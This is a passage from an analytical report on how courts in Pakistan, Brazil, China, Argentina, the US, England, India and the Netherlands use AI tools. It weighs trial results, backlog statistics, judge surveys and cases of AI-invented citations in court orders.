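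But a judge might ask JudgeGPT for a second opinion after reaching a view, or read its answer and reject it. The classification used only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's replies or the final rulings, so it can't show whether judges adopted the answers. In the trial's registration, Mehmood and colleagues said they could match the chatbot's text with the judgments to see how judges used it. The 2026 paper reports no such comparison, though it would be the most direct test their data allow of whether JudgeGPT replaced judges' own decisions in practice.

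JudgeGPT can also influence a decision when a judge asks it for information rather than a ruling. If it wrongly states that a deadline has passed, a judge who trusts the answer may dismiss a valid claim. Targeted training reduced the share of broad legal questions and shifted use towards improving and summarising text, where judges can more easily see mistakes.

The records also suggest that JudgeGPT played a part in few decisions. Each month, early users had about ten conversations, and the average judge decided about 115 cases. If judges delegated substantive work in a fifth of those conversations, they would have done so about twice a month, affecting fewer than 2% of cases. Judges differed widely, however, and some used JudgeGPT mainly to delegate while others never delegated to it. Judges may also have delegated to other chatbots, whose use the trial did not record. More than half of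 the control group reported using AI at least once or twice a week.

Judges used JudgeGPT so little that it is unlikely to have replaced them on a large scale, and a 32% gain in their output is hard to believe for the same reason. The Decoder argues that the productivity gains are probably a minimum because newer models write better and make fewer mistakes. Those models would also produce more convincing draft rulings, which could tempt judges to delegate more often.

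### The estimated saving of $38.50 per dollar

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saves the judicial system $38.50 for every dollar spent on it. They assume that a judge with the tool resolves 33% more cases, so eight judges can do the work of ten. The court would save two salaries of about $12,300 a year each and pay $624 a year to run JudgeGPT for the remaining eight judges.

No court has saved this money, and the researchers use the figure only to value the extra capacity. A government would save it only by employing fewer judges, which critics fear. Pakistan has so few judges that it would have good reason to keep all ten and resolve more cases. The calculation also leaves out the labour of developing and maintaining the tool, and it depends on the doubtful 33% gain.

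JudgeGPT could still be good value. Running it for 27 months cost about $64,000, roughly the annual pay of five judges. The researchers put the cost at $78 per active user a year, which a productivity gain of less than 1% would cover.

### Grouping similar rulings in Fortaleza

In *AI and Judicial Productivity*, Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes (2026) tested MIDAS, a tool used after a judge has ruled and one of many AI projects in Brazil's courts. The trial took place in Fortaleza, the capital of the state of Ceará. Ceará's courts received 692,630 new cases in 2025 and ended the year with more than a million pending.

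When a judge in Fortaleza issues a ruling, clerks in a central office prepare the document needed to carry it out, such as a summons, a notice to the parties or an order to seize property. Pierri and colleagues call each of these documents a case file, although it is not the full record of a case. The case usually can't move forward until a clerk has prepared the document.

MIDAS compares the wording of rulings that are waiting for a clerk and groups the similar ones. Suppose judges order the court to notify ten defendants in ten debt cases, and the orders are nearly identical except for the names, addresses and amounts. A clerk would normally open each order, work out what it requires and choose a template. MIDAS lets the clerk do this once for the whole group and then fill in the details for each defendant.

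The trial ran from 30 June to 14 August 2025 with 62 clerks. Of the 37 clerks who had MIDAS, 15 used it for all their work and 22 for part of it.

| | Clerks with MIDAS | Clerks without MIDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clerks | 37 | 25 |
| Documents produced | 30,393 | 13,221 |
| Share of documents that were urgent | 2% | 44% |
| Times a clerk produced more than 100 documents in a day | 24 | 2 |
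| Median days from ruling to document, non-urgent only | 6 | 2 |

Pierri and colleagues estimated that clerks with MIDAS produced about ten more documents a day, an increase of 37%, after allowing for differences between individual clerks. Assuming an eight-hour day spent entirely on this work, they calculate that the time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12. The true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 documents a day. The estimated gain was still about eight documents a day when the researchers left out every clerk who had ever produced more than 100 in a day.

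### Who did which work

The clerks were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the MIDAS group may have been faster from the start. Pierri and colleagues don't report the clerks' output before the trial, which would have shown whether it was. Their statistical model accounts for differences in speed between individual clerks, but it can't correct for one group having more fast clerks than the other.

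The researchers randomised rulings so that clerks with and without MIDAS would have similar work. A program shuffled the rulings in each group and sent some to clerks without MIDAS. But the work differed a lot. Urgent rulings couldn't wait for MIDAS to collect similar ones, so nearly all of them went to clerks without it. Even among non-urgent documents, 16% from clerks with MIDAS followed a final judgment, compared with 7% from clerks without it.

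Urgent work may slow clerks down by interrupting them, which would make MIDAS look better than it is. When Pierri and colleagues accounted for urgency and the type of ruling, the estimated gain stayed at about ten documents a day. This makes the mix of work a less likely explanation, though it can't rule out differences between the clerks. The result may also understate the gain from full use of MIDAS, because most of the clerks who had it used it for only part of their work.

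### Faster clerks, slower documents

Clerks with MIDAS produced more documents a day, but the documents took longer to appear. For non-urgent rulings, the median time from ruling to document was six days with MIDAS and two days without it. One likely reason is that batch work saves time only when several similar rulings are available, so some rulings must wait for others to arrive. Clerks with MIDAS may also have received older rulings.

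At four extra days per ruling, a case with ten rulings could spend 40 more days in the clerks' office, even though the clerks work more efficiently. Over a longer period the effect might reverse, because faster clerks can work through the waiting rulings and then process new ones sooner. The trial lasted under seven weeks, and Pierri and colleagues don't report how many rulings were waiting at the start and the end. A limit on how long MIDAS can hold a ruling would reduce both the delay and the time saved.

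MIDAS carries little risk of replacing judges, since the judge has already decided before the software reads anything. Pierri and colleagues add that a badly formed group wastes time but does not affect anyone's rights, because the clerk still controls the result. That is true if the clerk notices the mistake, but some of these documents start legal deadlines, and a clerk who chooses the wrong template for a group could send the wrong notice to ten people instead of one. The trial did not measure the quality of the documents.

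Pierri and colleagues also warn that MIDAS may only move the bottleneck from clerks to judges. If clerks carry out rulings faster, cases return sooner to judges, who may not have time for them. The researchers don't know whether the backlog shrank, or whether clerks would use some of the time saved to work less.

Ceará's courts now plan a statewide randomised trial that will include MIDAS and a second tool that helps judges draft decisions. The drafting tool could relieve the next bottleneck, but it would also bring AI into the drafting of decisions, which MIDAS does not do. The trial could measure both effects if it tracks pending cases as well as documents produced, and records how much judges change the drafts before signing them.

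## What courts that use these tools report

Most courts that use AI report how often staff use a tool, how long a task takes with it, or how many cases were pending before and after they adopted it. These courts have never tested their tools in a trial like the one in Fortaleza. Brazil publishes unusually detailed figures. Its courts had 9.4 million fewer pending cases at the end of 2025 than two years earlier, but a campaign to close old tax-collection cases can account for nearly all of that drop.

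### The main tools in Brazil

An official handbook listed 14 early AI projects in Brazil's courts in 2019. By 2023, at least 66 systems were running in more than half of the country's 92 courts, according to a count by the think tank Fundação Getulio Vargas cited in The Brazilian Report. Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) points out that many of the projects are uncoordinated, which makes them hard for outsiders to scrutinise.

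*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes the best-known tools. Despite its title, the article is not about the Pakistani chatbot. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped write the judiciary's rules on generative AI, so the account is well informed but not independent.

| Tool | Court | What it does | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICTOR | Supreme Court | Makes scanned files searchable and flags appeals that may raise a known constitutional question | A civil servant, who makes the final determination |
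| MARIA | Supreme Court | Drafts summaries and headnotes for opinions | The justices, who edit and approve them |
| Athos | Superior Court of Justice | Groups appeals that raise the same legal question | Court staff and legal analysts |
| Logos | Superior Court of Justice | Helps to assess appeals and draft rulings | The justice who signs the ruling |
| ASSIS | Rio de Janeiro state court | Drafts decisions and summaries from the case file | The judge who requests the draft |
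| ChatJT | Labour courts | Helps to produce rulings in line with precedent | The judge |

Brazil's Supreme Court accepts certain appeals only if they raise a constitutional question of general importance. VICTOR's developers trained the tool to match appeals to 28 such questions for which they had enough past cases. For each new appeal, it either suggests a match or returns "inconclusive", and an official reviews the result. Ferrari and colleagues give no accuracy rate or time saving for it.

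Sorting appeals faster does not reduce the number that arrive. *Courting AI* (2026) attributes the pressure on the Supreme Court partly to the constitution, which gives direct access to the court on a broad range of matters, and to appeal rules that let parties prolong a case.

MARIA carries less risk for the parties than a tool that drafts rulings, because it summarises an opinion instead of proposing one. Its mistakes could still mislead lawyers and judges who later read only the headnote. Logos, ASSIS and ChatJT assist much more directly with the decision. Brazilian rules require a human to review what they produce, but Blavatnik School of Government (2026) reports that checking whether courts follow the rules on AI is still difficult.

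### How much a Brazilian judge can review

*Justiça em Números 2025*, the annual report of Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), lists 4,300 pending cases per judge, compared with 145 in Europe. The CNJ oversees every Brazilian court except the Supreme Court. Only about 12% of cases settle. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the average judge issues about 8.6 final rulings per working day, as well as many decisions on motions and evidence. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour per ruling for all of the judge's work, including hearings.

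The Superior Court of Justice is under even more pressure. It judged 781,788 cases in 2025, and single justices made 560,938 of the decisions, according to the law firm BMA. The court has 33 justices, so each would have made an average of about 17,000 of these decisions, or 74 on each of 230 working days. At five minutes per decision, that would take each justice more than six hours a day.

Nobody can study 74 appeals a day, so the justices must already rely heavily on drafts by their staff. If Logos now writes the first version, the justices' role may hardly change. The staff's role could change more. An assistant who used to read the file to write a draft may now only edit one, and possibly no person will have read the whole file. To find out, the court could record how long staff keep the file open and how much of the draft they change.

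### What Athos is said to have achieved

Ferrari and colleagues credit Athos with measurably reducing caseloads. They take their figures from a notice by the Maranhão state court and from a 2022 case study of Athos by Guilherme Silva Figueiredo at the University of Brasília.

In 2020 and 2021, the Superior Court of Justice used Athos for 40% of the recurring legal questions it formally recognised, and internal requests to use the tool rose by 211%. These figures show that staff found Athos worth using, but they don't measure whether it saved time.

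By mid-2021, more than 350,000 cases had ended in lower courts through settlements, withdrawals or decisions not to appeal, and so never reached the court. The federal government's lawyers filed 11.2% fewer appeals of one type than in the same period a year earlier, and they withdrew over 1,400 other appeals.

Athos could have caused some of this. Once the court groups similar appeals and settles the legal question, a party that is bound to lose has less reason to continue. But the same period a year earlier fell in the first months of the pandemic, when courts were working abnormally. The government's lawyers also decide whether to appeal, and a new policy of dropping weak appeals would have produced the same numbers. A better test would compare appeals on questions that Athos had grouped with appeals on similar questions that it had not.

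Later totals are also hard to interpret. In 2024, the number of pending cases fell in every branch of the judiciary except the superior courts, where it rose by 6.4%. New cases there rose by 13%, so the larger backlog doesn't show that their AI tools failed. In 2025, the Superior Court of Justice resolved 4.8% more cases than it received, according to CNJ's *Monitoramento da Estratégia Nacional do Poder Judiciário* (2026). The court introduced Logos that February, but nobody knows how many cases it would have resolved without the tool.

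### Why Brazil's backlog fell

Brazil had 84.4 million pending cases in 2023, 79.1 million in 2024 and 75.0 million at the start of 2026, according to CNJ data in Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). The backlog shrank even though filings kept rising. Courts received about 40.7 million new cases in 2025, 61% more than in 2009, as Correio Braziliense's *Muitos processos para poucos juízes* (2026) reports. These figures don't show whether the growing number of AI tools contributed to the decline.

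A change in how courts treat unpaid taxes explains the fall better. When a Brazilian city, state or federal agency cannot collect a tax, it can sue the debtor. The case then stays pending while the court looks for the debtor and for property to seize. At the end of 2024, the average pending tax case had been open for six years and nine months, compared with two years and eleven months for other cases.

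The Supreme Court and the CNJ decided that courts should end many of the smaller tax cases. Melo and Fernandes, who studied the policy for claims below R$10,000, put the average cost of a tax case at R$9,277, so collecting a small debt could cost about as much as the debt itself. Courts ended about 13 million tax cases between October 2023 and July 2025, according to *Relatório Gestão* (2025), a management report on the judiciary. Governments filed 37% fewer tax cases in 2024 than in 2023. Cities instead used notaries more to register unpaid debts publicly, and their income from this rose by 124%.

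Subtracting the tax cases from the national totals shows how much of the backlog they account for.

| Pending cases, in millions | End of 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 84.4 | 75.0 (end of year) | −9.4 |
| Tax collection | 26.9 | 17.8 (July) | −9.1 |
| All other cases | 57.5 | about 57.2 | about −0.3 |

The backlog of non-tax cases barely changed, and it did not shrink at all if the number of tax cases fell by another 300,000 between July and December 2025.

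The subtraction is rough because the figures come from different dates and publications, and the CNJ sometimes revises its totals. Its 2025 report gave 80.6 million pending cases for the end of 2024, 1.5 million more than the later figure. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion.

The timing also favours the tax policy as an explanation. In 2023, when at least 66 AI systems were already running, courts closed about 35 million cases and received about as many, according to CNJ's *The Justice 4.0 Program* (2025). Closures rose 19.9% in 2024, the first full year of the mass closures.

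### What AI may have contributed

AI tools may still have helped courts resolve more cases. The CNJ reported that new cases rose by 2.5 million in 2024. Governments filed about 1.2 million fewer tax cases, so other new cases must have risen by about 3.7 million, or 11%. To keep the rest of the backlog level despite that growth, courts had to resolve more cases.

But the courts' spending also rose, from R$146.5 billion in 2024 to a record R$164 billion in 2025, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Gastos do Judiciário batem recorde e chegam a R$ 164 bilhões* (2026). Ending millions of tax cases may also have freed judges and clerks to work on other cases. The national totals can't show how much each of these changes contributed.

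AI could have helped with the tax cases, for example by finding files that met the conditions for closure. The policy would still be the reason the files could be closed, and AI would have helped carry it out faster. A simple database search might have done the same if the size of the debt and the date of the last activity were already on record.

State courts hold most of the backlog. According to Pierri and colleagues, they closed more than 30 million cases in 2025 but still ended the year with nearly 58 million pending. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take almost two years if no new cases arrived. The CNJ's earlier report gave a figure of 62.2 million for the end of 2024, so the backlog appears to have fallen by about 4 million.

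Brazil also has a national target for courts to judge more cases than they receive. Among the cases it covers, state courts received 20.15 million in 2025 and judged 20.62 million, a surplus of 470,000. The target covers fewer cases than the backlog does, so the surplus and the fall in the backlog are not fully comparable. But the surplus is so much smaller that most of the fall probably came from other kinds of closure. Even if the CNJ's whole downward revision for 2024 applied to state courts, their backlog would still have fallen by about 2.7 million, nearly six times the surplus.

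### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Comparing a court's case closures before and after it adopts a tool mixes the tool's effect with the effects of everything else that changed. Suppose a court closes 10,000 cases in one year, buys a drafting tool and closes 13,000 the next. If in that second year it also closed 2,000 dormant tax cases and hired staff who closed another 500, the tool can account for at most 500 of the 3,000 additional closures, a gain of 5% rather than 30%.

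*Relatório Anual 2026* (Pereira, 2026) reports that first-instance decisions in the state of Alagoas rose from 20,251 in January 2025 to 104,358 in March because one court judged a large number of tax cases. If the state had introduced an AI assistant in February, comparing January with March would have suggested that the assistant increased output fivefold.

Rio de Janeiro's state court, which has ASSIS, had a clearance rate of 122.96% in the first half of 2026. *Justiça do Rio julgou mais de 1 milhão de processos* (Corrêa, 2026) links the court's results to efficiency and digitisation. But the rate would also rise if fewer people sued or the court closed old files in bulk.

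In Ceará, the state that includes Fortaleza, judges finished an average of 1,631 cases each in 2025, up 40% from 1,164 in 2021. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) presents this as a result of the modernisation programme it supported with $28 million. The programme paid for AI, automation, new equipment, cybersecurity, performance dashboards and staff training, so even if it caused the whole increase, AI's share is unknown. Kenya's one-page reports reduced delays in some courts without any AI, and Ceará's dashboards may have had a similar effect.

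Courts were also still recovering from the pandemic in 2021, the starting year, so some improvement by 2025 was likely anyway. Case closures across Brazil rose by a fifth in 2024, which suggests that courts without Ceará's programme improved as well. A fair estimate of the programme's effect would subtract the improvement in similar states over the same four years.

The effects of digital records are especially hard to separate from those of AI. Brazil authorised electronic case files in 2006, and by 2021, 97.2% of new cases were filed electronically. Staff can search, copy and send these files without AI, and several people can work on one at once. Most AI tools need digital text, so a court often improves its records shortly before introducing AI or at the same time. A before-and-after comparison then measures the combined effect of both changes.

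Hidden use of AI causes the opposite error, an underestimate of the benefit. Ferrari and colleagues report that Brazilian judges were using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often through personal subscriptions, before their courts provided official tools. The judges used these chatbots to summarise files, transcribe hearings and compare witness statements. If judges switch from a private chatbot to an official one, their output may hardly change, even if both save them a lot of time. A comparison with other courts would also understate the benefit if judges there were using chatbots privately.

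Suppliers' figures need the same caution. Ferrari and colleagues repeat a claim that some systems can cut case processing time by over 50%, but their source is a page by IBM, which sells such systems.

Courts that introduce a tool in stages could cheaply get better evidence of its effect by choosing at random which offices receive it first and comparing them with the offices still waiting. They would also need to report tax cases and other bulk closures separately. Ceará's planned statewide trial could do both.

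### Software that looks for abusive lawsuits

In June 2026, the CNJ launched Brazil's newest project, Atalaia, an AI platform that searches for patterns in lawsuits filed across the country to identify artificial claims, abusive conduct and mass litigation. Edson Fachin, who heads both the Supreme Court and the CNJ, said AI would help judges without replacing them.

Atalaia could reduce the backlog more than a drafting tool if many of Brazil's 40 million new cases a year are abusive. It could also do more harm, because mass litigation isn't always abusive. If a bank charges a million customers an illegal fee, a law firm may file thousands of nearly identical claims that are all valid. Software that looks for repeated text would find the same pattern in these claims as in fraudulent ones.

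A judge who sees a warning before reading the claim may also treat the claimant with suspicion. The CNJ should therefore measure how many flagged claims turn out to be genuine, as well as how far filings fall, since a fall could mean that people with good claims had given up.

Some courts try to prevent hopeless claims by giving people better information. During the pandemic, the Federal Court of Espírito Santo launched a WhatsApp chatbot, Fale com a Ju ("Talk to Ju"), which explained who qualified for emergency aid and which documents they needed. Ferrari and colleagues say it helped reduce unnecessary claims but give no figure. Claimants still decide whether to file, though a wrong answer from the chatbot could discourage someone entitled to the aid.

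### Similar cases and sentencing alerts in China

China's courts use AI on a larger scale, as part of a national "smart court" programme. Ferrari and colleagues describe the Same Type Case Reference system, which finds and analyses comparable cases and drafts judgments. Some regions also offer prediction bots, self-service mediation and what the article calls "robojudges". The article's account of China relies on public documents and other scholars' work, while its account of Brazil also draws on Ferrari's experience as a judge.

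In 2022, an official at the Supreme People's Court claimed that smart courts had reduced judges' average workload by more than a third and saved the public 1.7 billion working hours in three years. By the formula for a judge's week, saving a third of the time would let judges handle 50% more cases. That is a larger gain than the trials in Pakistan and Fortaleza suggested, even for the people who used the tools. The claim also covers the whole smart-court programme, including online filing and hearings, which save people a trip to court but don't involve judgment prediction.

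Some Chinese systems issue an alert when a judge departs from past cases. A busy judge can avoid having to justify a departure by choosing a sentence within the usual range, and may also worry about how a superior will see an alert.

Alerts could also narrow the range of sentences judges give over time. Suppose the middle 90% of past sentences for a certain type of theft run from 8 to 20 months, and the software issues an alert for anything outside that range. If judges avoid alerts, nearly all new sentences will fall within it. When the developers recalculate the range from these new sentences, the middle 90% might run from 9 to 18 months, and a 19-month sentence, which used to be normal, would trigger an alert.

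This is not necessarily bad if the sentences outside the range came from prejudice or carelessness. A judge who gives one thief three times the usual sentence should have a reason. But the software can account for a good reason only if it appears in the data. If the database records only the value of the goods and previous convictions, a defendant who stole to pay for a child's medicine may look the same as any other.

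Researchers could measure the pressure by looking at sentences just inside the limits. If, after the alerts began, many more judges chose sentences of exactly 20 months and few chose 21, the alerts would probably be changing decisions. Researchers could then compare the reasons in those judgments with the case files to see whether judges had ignored relevant differences.

### Prometea's time savings in Argentina

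The public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires developed a program called Prometea with an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires. One of the program's main uses is to prepare the office's legal opinions in lawsuits by people seeking housing support from the city. It reads earlier rulings in the case, suggests which standard opinion fits, and fills in the document using answers from staff. A prosecutor reviews the opinion, and a court decides the case.

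According to the developers, preparing 1,000 housing opinions took 174 working days by hand and takes 45 with Prometea. The gain is plausible for repetitive documents, but the figures come from the office that built the program, and they cover only the time spent drafting opinions, which is one part of a family's wait for a ruling.

Much of the time Prometea saves comes from filling in standard documents, which ordinary software can do once a person has chosen the right template. Prediction is used only to suggest the template. To measure what prediction adds, the office could compare Prometea with a version that fills in the documents but leaves the choice of template to staff. If that version were nearly as fast, the office could keep most of the time savings without the risk that staff accept a wrong suggestion.

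Prometea does not formally replace a judge, because the prosecutor's opinion does not decide the case. Prometea could still influence the court if judges usually follow the prosecutor. Both the prosecutor and the judge would have to miss a mistake for it to affect the ruling, but each might assume that the other had checked.

### Pilots in Los Angeles, England and India

The Los Angeles Superior Court is piloting Learned Hand, an AI assistant designed for judges. It can evaluate the tool better than most courts because the audit of its default judgments measured how often staff missed defects without AI. That audit covered only debt cases. For any other work it gives the assistant, the court would need a similar audit as a baseline for checking whether faster decisions contain more errors.

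In June 2026, the UK government announced a trial of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales. The tools will summarise documents, research precedents, manage files and identify cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants*. The Ministry of Justice promised to test them in "highly controlled" environments and said AI would play no role in judicial decisions.

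Ministers hope to save thousands of hours of preparation. The Crown Court sits for more than 100,000 days a year, so even 10,000 hours would be only about six minutes per sitting day. Finding cases that are ready for trial could save more time if it keeps trials from collapsing on the day. The ministry could test this by comparing how many trials start on time in courts with and without the tool.

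An AI summary can affect a ruling by leaving something out, which makes it harder to keep the promise that AI will play no role in decisions. Andrew Thomas, vice-chairman of the Criminal Bar Association, warned that "the devil is always in the details" and called for checks on the tools.

India is also testing tools that leave the decision to the judge. The Legal Research Analysis Assistant helps judges find law, and Digital Courts 2.1 lets them dictate orders and translate text. Both were still in pilot testing on 31 July 2026, according to a ministerial reply in IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026). The reply included no results.

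The dictation tool could help settle the disagreement about where Indian cases get stuck. If former Chief Justice Chandrachud is right about transcription and translation, courts with Digital Courts 2.1 should soon resolve noticeably more cases than similar courts without it.

India has set aside 535.7 million rupees for AI and other new technology in the current phase of its court digitisation project. That is less than 10 rupees for each pending case. The amount may be enough to develop software that all courts can share, but it would cover little of the new computers, training and technical support that district courts might also need.

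### Deciding before the software drafts

According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Netherlands* (2026), the District Court of Rotterdam tested an AI drafting tool in early 2025 on real criminal cases that a judge had already decided, so the tool did not suggest the outcome. The court gave it selected and edited information from the cases, and it drafted only the reasons for the sentence. Clerks and judges then revised the text, and the court told the parties that it had used AI.

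Having the judge decide before an LLM drafts the reasons protects that first decision from the software's influence. But judges sometimes discover while explaining a decision that the reasons don't support it. An LLM can produce fluent reasons for either outcome, so a judge who receives a finished explanation may never notice the problem. A court could check for this by comparing how often judges change their minds when they write the reasons themselves and when the tool drafts them.

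The Dutch judiciary's own chatbot, RechtspraakGPT, is more restricted. Staff may use it for memos, policy documents and presentations, and filters block personal data and requests such as "draft a decision". These limits make it very unlikely to replace a judge, but they also prevent staff from using it for most of the work that delays cases.

The Dutch risk-scoring tool OxRec shows what can go wrong when nobody records how advice affects decisions. Probation officers used it about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending when they prepared advice for prosecutors and courts, and a person was always involved. The probation service suspended OxRec in February 2026 after an inspectorate found that it could overestimate or underestimate the risk and might discriminate. By June, it was still unclear how many flawed scores probation officers had relied on and judges had then taken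 into account.

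## Surveys of judges and reports of errors

Courts rarely record how a tool's output affects a ruling, so outsiders mostly learn how judges use AI by asking them. In surveys, many judges report using AI for research, and very few report using it to decide cases. But known errors show that some judges have issued AI-written text that nobody had properly checked. Neither the surveys nor the known errors show how often this happens.

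### What US federal judges report

For the strongest survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 (22.3%) replied. About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly. They used legal research products, such as Westlaw's AI search, more than general chatbots.

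Even among the judges who replied, the share of users is uncertain. When a later question asked about tasks, 51% answered that they did not use AI in their work. They included 15 judges who had just reported using a tool, three of them weekly. The other answers to that question show what judges use AI for:

| Task | Judges reporting it, out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 (30.0%) |
| Reviewing documents | 17 (15.5%) |
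| Drafting text that is not part of a case, such as letters | 8 (7.3%) |
| Informing decisions | 5 (4.5%) |
| Editing orders, opinions and other case documents | 3 (2.7%) |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other case documents | 2 (1.8%) |
| Making decisions | 2 (1.8%) |

The two judges in the last row come closest to saying that AI replaces them, but the survey had no follow-up question about what they meant. If the sample is representative, about 30 federal judges use AI to make decisions, but with only two such answers, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from a handful to more than 100.

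The sample may not be representative, because judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, or judges who use it may have preferred not to. The share of users among all 502 judges would be 14% if none of the 390 who did not reply had used AI, and 91% if all of them had. The true share is probably far from both figures, but the survey's margin of error of nine percentage points accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled, not for bias in who replied.

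About 40% of judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and several said they did not know what their staff did. A third of judges permitted AI in chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it and 24% had no official policy. Only 39% recalled court administrators offering training, but most of those judges had attended.

The survey had no question about whether judges tell the parties when they use AI, so it can't show whether a litigant would have any chance to object.

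### State courts and other countries

Training is also patchy in the state courts, where most US judges work. The Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts surveyed 116 state and local judges and other court staff, and only 39% said their court provided AI training, according to the institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026). Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* reports that California ordered its 58 superior courts to write policies on generative AI without addressing training.

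Most of the state court staff surveyed already used AI, but mostly through public chatbots such as ChatGPT. Just over 10% said their court had built AI into its operations. About half of the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research. Only 2% of all respondents used it for scheduling, although many described scheduling as slow or labour-intensive.

These figures are weaker evidence than the federal ones. The institute gives no response rate, its parent company sells AI tools to courts, and the respondents include administrators and IT staff. The difference in which tools they use is still plausible, since federal judges have access to AI products through contracts with legal publishers.

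The most widely cited international figure comes from a 2023 UNESCO survey, in which 44% of "judicial operators" used AI tools for work, while only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training (UNESCO, 2024). According to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, the survey had just over 500 respondents in 96 countries, or about five per country. They included prosecutors, so 44% is not the share of judges who used AI. The figure also predates today's tools, but DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) still relied on it.

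About half of judges and court staff in Brazil had some experience with generative AI by 2024, according to a CNJ survey summarised by the law firm Justen, Pereira, Oliveira & Talamini (2026). That figure does not distinguish people who had tried a chatbot once from those who used one for every ruling.

Judges in England and Wales have access to Microsoft Copilot, but nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of how they use it. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that tools are spreading faster than independent evidence about their effects. Senior judges are still optimistic. Vos (2026), who heads the civil courts there, predicted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that AI would enter every aspect of judges' work and speed it up. In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promised "robust testing" in its *Position Statement on the Judicial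 use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which could begin to fill the gap in evidence if the judiciary publishes the results.

### How judges describe their own use

Judges who adopted AI early tend to say they decide first and let the software draft afterwards. Wu (2026) quotes three of them in *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, a Washington Post article. Xavier Rodriguez is a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the federal survey. Samantha Jessner is testing Learned Hand in the Los Angeles Superior Court, in a one-year pilot limited to certain civil motions. Christopher Patterson is chief judge of a Florida circuit court that is testing AI on both old and active cases.

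All three also use AI before they decide:

- Rodriguez has a tool turn the filings into a timeline before a hearing, which would take a law clerk 30 minutes to an hour. Rodriguez may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument.
- In an age discrimination case, Rodriguez would upload all the evidence and ask for statements that appear discriminatory.
- Patterson asks whether the law supports the arguments in the parties' filings.
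- Jessner asks for the leading California authorities on a subject.

These uses could affect a ruling more than the drafting does. Suppose the tool finds six of the seven damaging remarks in the discrimination case but misses the one in which a manager explains the dismissal. The judge might conclude that the evidence is too thin for a trial. Deciding before the software drafts the ruling would not help, because the tool would already have missed the remark. Asking only for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument could also bias a judge's preparation, though the judge can easily ask for weaknesses in the defendant's.

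Rodriguez calls the tool "an extra set of eyes" and says it does not replace the judge's own preparation. If judges do still read the evidence themselves, the risk is small, because they can notice the seventh remark.

The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute arranged interviews with 13 judges from ten states in late 2025, choosing known early adopters. The center's *Judicial use of generative AI* reports that all 13 said judges must remain "the deciders". They valued AI most for administrative work such as planning events and drafting speeches, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, and some also used it to summarise long filings or draft text.

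The judges' unanimity on this point is weak evidence about the software's influence, because a judge is unlikely to tell an interviewer that software decides cases and may not notice when a summary has affected the outcome. Records of use are better evidence. In Pakistan, where researchers could classify the prompts, about a fifth were requests for JudgeGPT to provide the substance of a decision.

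### Two US orders with invented citations

In 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, issued orders containing errors that AI had introduced. Neals's order was in a securities class action, and Wingate's was in a challenge to the state education board's teaching policies. According to Wu, the orders between them cited nonexistent cases, misdescribed a plaintiff's allegations and attributed invented quotations to plaintiffs. The judges blamed a clerk and an intern who had used AI.

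Simply looking up each citation would have shown that some of the cases did not exist, and comparing the orders with the plaintiffs' filings could have revealed the false allegations and quotations. Lawyers noticed the errors and alerted the judges, who corrected the orders. The Senate Judiciary Committee criticised both judges, and Neals banned generative AI in chambers for legal research and drafting court documents.

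The two orders are evidence of practical replacement, at least for part of the judge's work, because they gave a court's authority to statements no judge had verified. They do not show that AI determined who won, since a judge may have settled the result and left the writing to staff, as judges did long before AI. But a careless clerk working without AI is more likely to misread a real case than to invent one.

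A ban on AI in chambers works only if staff obey it, and even then invented cases could enter a ruling through lawyers' briefs. One judge in the federal survey, who handles 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, doubted being able to spot invented cases in briefs unless the opposing lawyers pointed them out. Looking up every citation before the judge signs the ruling would catch them, whether they came from staff or from a brief.

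Two known failures are weak evidence of the overall error rate. Shah and Levy count about 247,000 civil cases filed in federal court in fiscal year 2025, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. The known errors are also the easiest kind to find, because a lawyer can prove within minutes that a cited case does not exist. An order that relies on a misleading summary is harder to spot because it cites real cases and looks normal. Errors are probably also harder to catch when one side has no lawyer or does not take part, as in most debt cases in Los Angeles.

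A court could estimate how often its orders cite invented cases by drawing 1,000 past orders at random and looking up every case they cite. If none contained an invented case, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. Software could do most of the lookups. The audit would miss real cases that an order misdescribes, so a person would need to read a smaller sample of orders in full.

### The Dutch judge who asked about solar panels

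In 2024, a judge in the Dutch city of Nijmegen used ChatGPT to help establish a fact in a dispute between two homeowners. One had added a floor to a house, and the other complained that it made their solar panels less efficient. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (2024), the judge asked the chatbot how long solar panels last and what electricity costs on average. The judge estimated the life of panels from 2009 at 25 to 30 years, "partly on the basis of ChatGPT", and settled on 27.5.

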